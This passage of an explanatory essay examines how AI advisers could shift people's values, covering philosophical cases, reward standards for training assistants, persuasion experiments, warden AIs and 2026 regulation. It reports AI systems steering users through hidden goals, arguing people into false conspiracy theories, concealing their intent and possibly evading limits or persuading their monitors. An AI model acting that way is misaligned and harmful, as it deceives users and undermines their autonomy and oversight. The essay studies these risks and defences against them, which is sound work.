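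The person who looks back on the process has also already changed. If someone showed the resident the full record of late-night jokes, the resident might shrug and say the jokes had worked. An AI could also leave someone's reasoning intact but supply nearly everything they reason about, as the coding agent did for the analysts in Herdagdelen's experiment. Asking whether anyone bypassed the person's judgment is therefore a more reliable way to detect brainwashing than to detect a one-sided adviser.

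### Consenting to become someone else

An AI would find it difficult to avoid these problems by describing the change in advance and asking for permission. The philosopher Derek Parfit gives an example that shows why in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates in several years. He plans to give the land to the peasants, but fears that his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. He regards his ideals as essential to who he is, and tells her that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

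If the middle-aged nobleman asks for his land back, his wife has to choose between his request and her promise to his younger self. Parfit suggests that she may see the promise as one made to the young man she married, and feel that his older self can't release her from it. But the older man is the one who has to live without the land. The reasons for his change also matter, because his wife would want to know whether he had become greedy or had discovered that the plan would leave the peasants worse off.

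AI advisers could face the same choice every day. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) examines how a personalised adviser should respond when a user rejects values they once asked it to support. Insisting on the old values may obstruct a genuine change of mind, while adopting whatever the user says now may indulge a moment of weakness. A lapsed vegetarian who says they no longer object to eating meat may have changed their view, or may be making excuses for eating it. The adviser may also have misunderstood the user's values from the start.

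Lang proposes that the adviser reason with the user and ask for more justification when a change in values is sudden, large and poorly explained. The adviser should normally favour the values the user has endorsed after deliberation, but let the user overturn them. Lang mentions Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. An adviser that always defended the user's declared values would have told Huck to turn Jim in.

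This is a sensible way to treat a user, but it gives the adviser a good deal of power. Someone with good reasons for a change might lose the argument because they can't express them well, and everyone would be in that position with a superintelligent adviser.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises another difficulty for consent. Paul imagines someone who can become a vampire. Their friends have all done it and recommend it, but say that no human can understand what it is like. The person can't judge the experience in advance, and having it would change the preferences they judge it by. Having a child can be like this. If an AI offered to make the resident indifferent to nature, it could describe the change accurately and in full detail, and the resident might still not know what they were agreeing to.

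The philosopher Agnes Callard has a partial answer, which Ammann uses to explain Daniel's case. People can aspire to a value before they fully grasp it. Daniel has only an inkling of what is good about jazz, but he acts on it, learns a little and decides whether to continue, so he never has to approve the whole change at once.

However, even when consenting step by step, the resident could agree twenty times to care very slightly less about nature. A slightly different person would give permission each time, and the one who first agreed might be horrified by the result. To guard against this, people would need to compare themselves now and then with who they were at the start, and be able to go back.

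### Eight standards for an AI

An engineer has to solve the nobleman's problem, because an AI trained to satisfy people has to satisfy some version of them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health instead of helping her to eat well. Alice would end up content, but her earlier self would have been appalled. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards, which differ mainly in whose judgment counts.

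| Standard | Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Encourages the AI to make the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old values or push someone into a life they come to hate |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the AI | Stops the AI from aiming at anything better, and still allows some harmful influence |
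| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the AI doesn't alter how they develop | Often leaves the AI with nothing useful to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring the future | Allows clickbait and limits what the AI can do |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and the AI may still push the person away from that version |
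| Unambiguous improvement | Every version the person could become | A single version can veto almost anything |

Final reward corresponds to approval afterwards and gives an AI the most freedom to manipulate. Under this standard, even an AI that could act only once would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots resembles this standard, because people judge an answer after reading it, when flattery or a confident tone may already have swayed them.

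Privileged reward seems more attractive if the chosen version of the person is the one they would be with full information and no biases. But that version is hypothetical, so someone else has to decide what it would want, and in doing so they already assume an answer to the moral question.

Carroll and colleagues propose unambiguous improvement themselves. For every version of the person that the AI's actions could bring about, it requires

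score of the AI's plan ≥ score of doing nothing

Suppose that doing nothing scores 0 for both the health-conscious Alice and the hungry one. If ordering the fast food scores −5 for the first and +8 for the second, the AI may not order it, although the total is positive. If suggesting a healthier burger scores +3 and +2, it passes. Should several plans pass, the AI must pick one that no other passing plan beats for one version of Alice without being worse for another. (The numbers are invented.)

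This standard protects Alice better than the others, but in Bob's case the two versions of him disagree so completely that the AI may do nothing at all. The problem would grow with the AI's abilities, because every version of a person it could create gets a veto, and a superintelligence might be able to turn Alice into almost anyone.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a limitation that all eight standards also share. In their model, people score what the AI does but can't directly score a change from one version of themselves to another. Daniel and Elsa differ in exactly that respect. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model to include such preferences. They are cautiously optimistic, because even without a complete theory of how to do it, people manage to help friends whose values are changing.

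### Could the process have led anywhere?

A different test came out of an online discussion of an essay about hacking humans by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. One participant asked how an AI would differ from a very charismatic person. Another replied that people judge methods of influence partly by how powerful they are. People accept a calm twenty-minute chat, but they call it brainwashing to repeat the same message to someone for twenty days while depriving them of sleep. An AI might achieve the effects of brainwashing through the calm chat.

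The proposed test is whether the AI could use the same method to convince anyone of anything. If it could, the fact that someone now believes a conclusion is no reason to think the conclusion is right. Probability theory shows why:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance the method convinces if the conclusion is right / chance it convinces if the conclusion is wrong)

Suppose the resident begins undecided about a claim, with odds of 1 to 1 that it is right. If a discussion would convince them 60 per cent of the time when the claim is right and 20 per cent when it is wrong, then being convinced by it raises the odds to 3 to 1. If a method would convince them 95 per cent of the time either way, being convinced by it leaves the odds at 1 to 1, however certain the resident feels.

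An AI able to argue for anything might choose to argue only for what is right. The resident would then have good reason to believe the AI, but that reason would be its honesty rather than anything in the discussion. They would be trusting an authority while feeling that they had reached the conclusion themselves.

The test is harder to apply to values, because people disagree about whether a value can be right or wrong. One way around this is to ask whether the person would have reached the same view after hearing other people argue for different views. If the person would have come to love or hate wealth depending only on which attitude the AI promoted, the new value reflects the AI's choice.

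Failing the test is enough to discredit a method, but a method can pass and still be illegitimate. For example, a drug that could only make people kinder would pass. Powerful influence is not always suspect, either. Some parents worry that university will change their children's values, and it sometimes does, but lecturers disagree with one another, and none of them can decide what values each student ends up with.

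Unlike the other standards, this one is fairly easy to test. Researchers could randomly choose the conclusion an AI argues for and measure how often people adopt it. Today's systems partly fail this test. The models in Costello's experiment could argue people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them, though they were far from convincing everyone.

### If values always drift

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that much of this value change needs preventing. Values have changed in every age, and most of our ancestors would dislike much of what we believe. Hanson argues that much of the fear of AI is a fear that future values will differ from ours, which would probably happen even without AI. To stop this change, one generation would have to control the values of all later ones, which Hanson considers a danger in itself.

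Attempts to preserve today's values could also preserve moral mistakes. If people in 1700 had made their values permanent, slavery might still be widely accepted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Western thinkers came to treat even individual autonomy, the value that critics of manipulation defend, as a basic moral value only in modern times.

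Even if it is normal for values to change, not every cause of change is acceptable, just as the fact that people have always died does not excuse murder. The history standard allows values to change in almost any way, as long as people's own judgment contributes to the change. An AI that steered a whole population's values would threaten this freedom as much as a generation that tried to lock in the values of the next.

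The conditions under which values drift also matter. Hanson has more recently warned that modern culture may be drifting in harmful directions, because there are fewer separate cultures and the pressures that once weeded out bad ideas have weakened. His warning is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear from AI, and it suggests that he objects more to central control than to concern about drift.

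### Improving people in secret

Some ethicists have argued that if a drug could make people more moral, governments should require everyone to take it, because a few malicious people may soon be able to kill millions. In a 2019 paper, the philosopher Parker Crutchfield argued that if such a programme ought to be compulsory, it ought also to be secret. He treats it as a public health measure, like adding a substance to the water supply. People who didn't know about the programme would not have to be forced, so a secret programme might interfere with their lives less than an open one. It would also reach everyone equally, and nobody could avoid it.

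Crutchfield's claim is conditional, and one can reject it by denying that such a programme should be compulsory. But manipulation may sometimes be justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, and a friend who manipulates someone into not returning to an abusive partner. Many people would approve of both. Shlomo Cohen goes further and argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, since people constantly use mild forms of it to put each other at ease.

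Massimo Renzo replies that even kind manipulation imposes the manipulator's aim on someone who should be free to choose. One can accept this and still think the interrogator acted rightly, because saving lives outweighed the wrong. The friend's case also differs from Crutchfield's programme because the person had already decided to leave and the friend was helping them keep to that decision. A secret programme would replace the values people might have used to accept or reject it.

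Whoever ran the programme might also be wrong about what makes people better. A drug meant to reduce aggression could make people too docile to resist a tyrant. In an open programme, critics could point this out and doctors could compare those who took the drug with those who refused. Secrecy would remove most of these checks. A superintelligence running a similar programme through conversation could also make people less inclined to look for mistakes.

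Asked about value changes that people might welcome in hindsight, Ammann said that a concern for legitimacy would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the process somehow respected each person's part in the change. Ammann accepts this even though refusing to press the button could mean more wars. An AI could still argue openly for peace and let people reject its arguments, though this would change fewer minds and take longer.

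## Detecting and resisting the influence

People can reject an AI's influence only if they notice it or someone points it out. They often don't notice it on their own, like the analysts who repeated an agent's arguments without mentioning the agent. They would need less help if good ideas tended to win arguments even when the influence went unnoticed.

### If truth has no head start

The conspiracy-theory experiments by Costello and colleagues suggest that a dishonest AI need not argue worse than an honest one or lose to it. In three of the four experiments, the AI was allowed to invent evidence, and an automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

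| AI | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory, in points | Fall in belief when it argued against it, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

GPT-5.2 was the exception. It usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points.

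If an AI can persuade people of false claims as easily as true ones, its success in convincing someone is poor evidence that it is right. People's beliefs would then depend heavily on who instructs the systems they talk to. Rival systems might expose or offset one another's falsehoods, but that check would be missing if most people used the same system.

Truth did have some smaller advantages. In the first experiment, arguments against a theory moved 16 per cent of people by 40 points or more, while arguments in favour moved only 7 per cent that far. Arguments against a theory also made people much less willing to post in support of it, while arguments for it made them only slightly more willing.

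Corrections worked well too. After the AI had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have misled them, and a second AI rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But the correction came immediately, from a system that had the full transcript and the first AI's instructions. Someone misled by an AI for years would rarely get that kind of help.

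Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its ability to promote conspiracies by roughly two-thirds, partly because in about 15 per cent of conversations it didn't make the case for the theory and often argued against it. When it did make the case, it kept 64 per cent of its usual effect by arranging true facts misleadingly. An accuracy rule would probably protect values less well than beliefs, because an assistant could favour wealth over nature by truthfully describing everything attractive about wealth and never mentioning nature, which would leave no false claim to correct.

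### Warnings and practice

A short warning can make people less susceptible to AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, in which an AI tried to change each person's view on a political question. Some participants first saw a warning that developers or users can instruct language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. People who saw no warning moved by an average of 8.4 points out of 100, and the warning cut the shift by about half. It did not measurably reduce people's general trust in AI. Telling them which way the AI would push gave no detectable extra protection.

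Notices that name an AI as the author without revealing a motive have been less effective. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that policy messages shifted readers' views by nearly 10 points whether or not they carried such a label, though almost everyone believed the labels.

Revealing the motive isn't always enough either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly designated a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored and asked 2,012 people to choose a book. When a chatbot promoted the sponsored books, 61.2 per cent of people chose one. When the researchers also warned people beforehand and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5 per cent did, a drop that could be due to chance. Perhaps the shoppers saw little reason to resist, since a sponsored book might suit them well, whereas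 people discussing politics had an opinion to defend. If so, warnings would best protect the values that people already know they hold.

The same experiment suggests that a persuader is less effective when it has to hide its intent. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to conceal its intent, the share of shoppers choosing a sponsored book fell to 40.7 per cent. Random choice would have produced 20 per cent, so concealment removed about half of the chatbot's effect, even though only 15 per cent of shoppers noticed any bias. A persuader that doesn't hide its intent risks exposure. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began raising a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, which soon made the news.

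Warnings in experiments appear just before the conversation, but someone who saw the same notice every day would probably stop reading it. Inoculation, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961, aims to give people a defence that doesn't depend on a warning. They practise answering a weak version of an argument before they face the full one. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which the protection extended to arguments that the training had not covered. It also describes a campaign that showed about 5.4 million YouTube users 90-second videos about tricks such as scapegoating, which made viewers slightly better at recognising the tricks. However, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that points out manipulative tactics, notes that people may spot manipulation and still follow the advice, or reject the advice without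 spotting anything.

Inoculation may work well for values. McGuire first tested it on beliefs so widely shared that people had never needed to defend them, such as the benefits of brushing one's teeth. People have often never had to defend their values either, which may be why attacking equality directly worked so well in the experiment that Hanel and colleagues describe. A lesson could let the resident practise answering a few poor arguments for not caring about nature. But the same method could teach the man who despises his immigrant neighbours to dismiss good reasons to like them.

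### A second AI as guardian

People could also use their own AI to watch for manipulation by other AIs. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people make four decisions with an AI's help, such as which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the assistant had a hidden goal, usually to steer them towards a worse choice. Some participants also had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and privately advised them when it detected possible manipulation. The manipulative assistants succeeded 65.4 per cent of the time without a warden and 30.4 per cent with one. The warden was a weaker model than the manipulator, which is encouraging for the prospect of using weaker systems to help supervise stronger ones.

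The warden also made people too suspicious of honest assistants, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common manipulation is. If a fraction p of conversations is manipulative and all bad decisions matter equally, then for every 100 conversations

net decisions improved = 35.0p − 8.6(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is above about 0.2. If one conversation in a thousand were manipulative, a manipulated decision would have to be about 245 times as harmful as losing a good decision to a false alarm. The calculation makes wardens look somewhat worse than they are, because some false alarms did little damage. For example, people who wouldn't give an honest coding assistant access to a whole folder usually offered it the specific files it needed. Losing a value one cares about could also easily be hundreds of times worse than picking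 the second-best fund.

The investment task revealed a problem more closely connected with values. An honest adviser recommended the fund with the best average return. The warden was trying to protect users from influence, but it treated this advice as possible manipulation and itself pushed some of them towards caution by strengthening their existing wish to avoid the worst outcome.

A guardian that read all of a person's conversations for years could influence that person more than most of the systems it watched. The person would have to trust it, and the participants seemed inclined to, rating their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5. Using several guardians from rival companies would help only if they didn't share the same biases, and Rahman and colleagues found that three companies' chatbots moved people in nearly the same direction. A superintelligence might also persuade the guardian,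 since the guardian has to read everything the superintelligence writes. A guardian that looks for suspicious messages would also miss a slow change produced by thousands of messages that each look innocent.

Even an effective guardian could encourage people to stay in a conversation they should leave, because its alerts can imply that further exposure is safe. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* calls this a "protective honeypot". Sometimes the best protection is to stop using the system.

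### Limits on what a system may know or say

Keeping personal information from an AI would so far have done little to make it less persuasive. Wachowiak and colleagues gave some manipulative assistants the user's personality scores and background knowledge. Those assistants' success rose by 20 points in one task and fell by 19 in another, but the effect was not reliable in any task. The study was small, and a superintelligence with years of someone's messages might use that information much more effectively.

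Limiting how much an AI says might do more. Hackenburg's AI lost its entire lead over coached debaters when it had to write at their length and pace. But a limit would also make assistants less useful for honest work, so companies would be reluctant to adopt one unless their competitors did too.

All these limits depend on a developer who wants to impose them. The first of Costello's experiments used a model whose safeguards researchers had removed. A superintelligence pursuing its own goals might also evade its limits without human help.

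### Finding a small shift in a large population

If individuals miss a gradual change in their values, researchers might still find it by comparing people who use a system with people who don't. The number of people they would need in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the shift in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the study 80 per cent power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting a real shift of that size.

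| Shift (d) | People per group | With earlier answers taken into account | When testing all 19 of Schwartz's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 800 | 2,960 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 3,200 | 11,900 |
| 0.02 | 39,200 | 20,000 | 74,100 |

(The third column assumes a correlation of 0.7 between a person's earlier and later answers. The last column leaves out that adjustment and uses a stricter threshold, because 19 separate tests would produce about one false alarm on average.)

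A shift of 0.05 standard deviations would move the average person only from the 50th percentile to the 52nd, and nobody would notice it in a friend. But if it happened every year in the same direction, it would add up to one standard deviation in 20 years.

The trial by Velez and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. With 2,566 people in the final comparison, their estimate of 0.034 had a standard error of 0.018, so the true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from zero to 0.07.

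Companies with hundreds of millions of users could easily find enough people. For instance, they could keep a randomly chosen group on an older version of an assistant and give everyone Schwartz's questionnaire once a year. The comparison would have to run for a long time because some effects of online services keep growing. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports that when the music service Pandora changed how many advertisements people heard, the effect after a year could be more than double the effect after two months.

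People in the comparison group would still talk to people who used the new version. If users shifted by 0.10 and passed half of that shift on to the comparison group, the study would find a difference of only 0.05. Detecting that difference would take four times as many people, and the result would still understate the change by half. Researchers could assign whole towns instead of individuals, but that would leave far fewer independent units to compare. They would also have to start early, since nobody can form an unexposed group once everyone uses the system.

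Gausen argues that only randomised trials with people can measure the effect of a persuasive argument, because that effect depends on who reads it and what they already think. Testing the AI alone would be cheaper, and auditors can still search its answers for a slant.

A comparison group would also reveal a shift in values even if everyone affected was happy with it and never complained, but it couldn't show whether the process had been legitimate. Telling people about the influence may not undo it. After Salvi's participants learned which books the chatbot had promoted, the share who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by only about 5 percentage points, from roughly a third. Many of them may simply have liked the book, and people with altered values might likewise say that they like their new values.

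### The rules in late 2026

The European Union has the most direct law. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques when these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if nobody intended these effects. The Act also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic circumstances. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 prohibited more practices, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

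Other EU laws overlap with these bans. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that online platforms may not design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, and that companies must process personal data fairly. It adds that regulators still need to clarify how these duties fit with the AI Act.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to assess four large-scale risks. One is harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed, but they have done much less about manipulation than about weapons or hacking.

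OpenAI removed persuasion from its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead rely on its terms of service, restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and monitor how people used its models. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and often needed solutions across society, but TheZvi found that argument unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the policy again because of a model's hacking ability.

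The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote partly to comply with the EU code, covers manipulation but describes the company's approach to it as "exploratory". The framework sets three tiers of danger each for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring is a reasonable way to catch a government that uses ChatGPT to run fake accounts, but it is less suited to detecting a change in people's values that comes from millions of ordinary conversations in which no user is doing anything wrong.

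Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an exploratory threshold for manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm is likely to result. Google DeepMind (2026) tests for this by randomly assigning people to either an AI that tries to steer them or a comparison without AI, then measuring their attitudes and behaviour. But the framework treats manipulation as something bad actors do with a model, so it doesn't cover a scheming AI or unintended drift.

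Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy but set no threshold for persuasion because it thought researchers didn't yet understand the ability well enough.

These rules fit sudden, visible harm much better than slow changes in values. To use the AI Act, the resident who gradually stopped caring about nature would have to identify a decision that the assistant had distorted and a significant harm that followed, though they might be content. In OpenAI's framework, the examples of severe harm are single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars in losses. Google even treats slowness as a reason for lighter protection, on the grounds that harm from manipulation develops less quickly and that society can defend itself. But society can do so only if people notice the change while enough of them still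 object to it.

To detect slow changes in people's values, a rule could require the largest AI companies to keep long-term comparison groups and let independent researchers publish the results. The results would show how far and in which direction people had moved, so the rule would not have to define a harmful value. It would be harder to decide whether to reverse a shift that most of the people affected were happy with, and few people would want a government or an AI company to make that decision for them.
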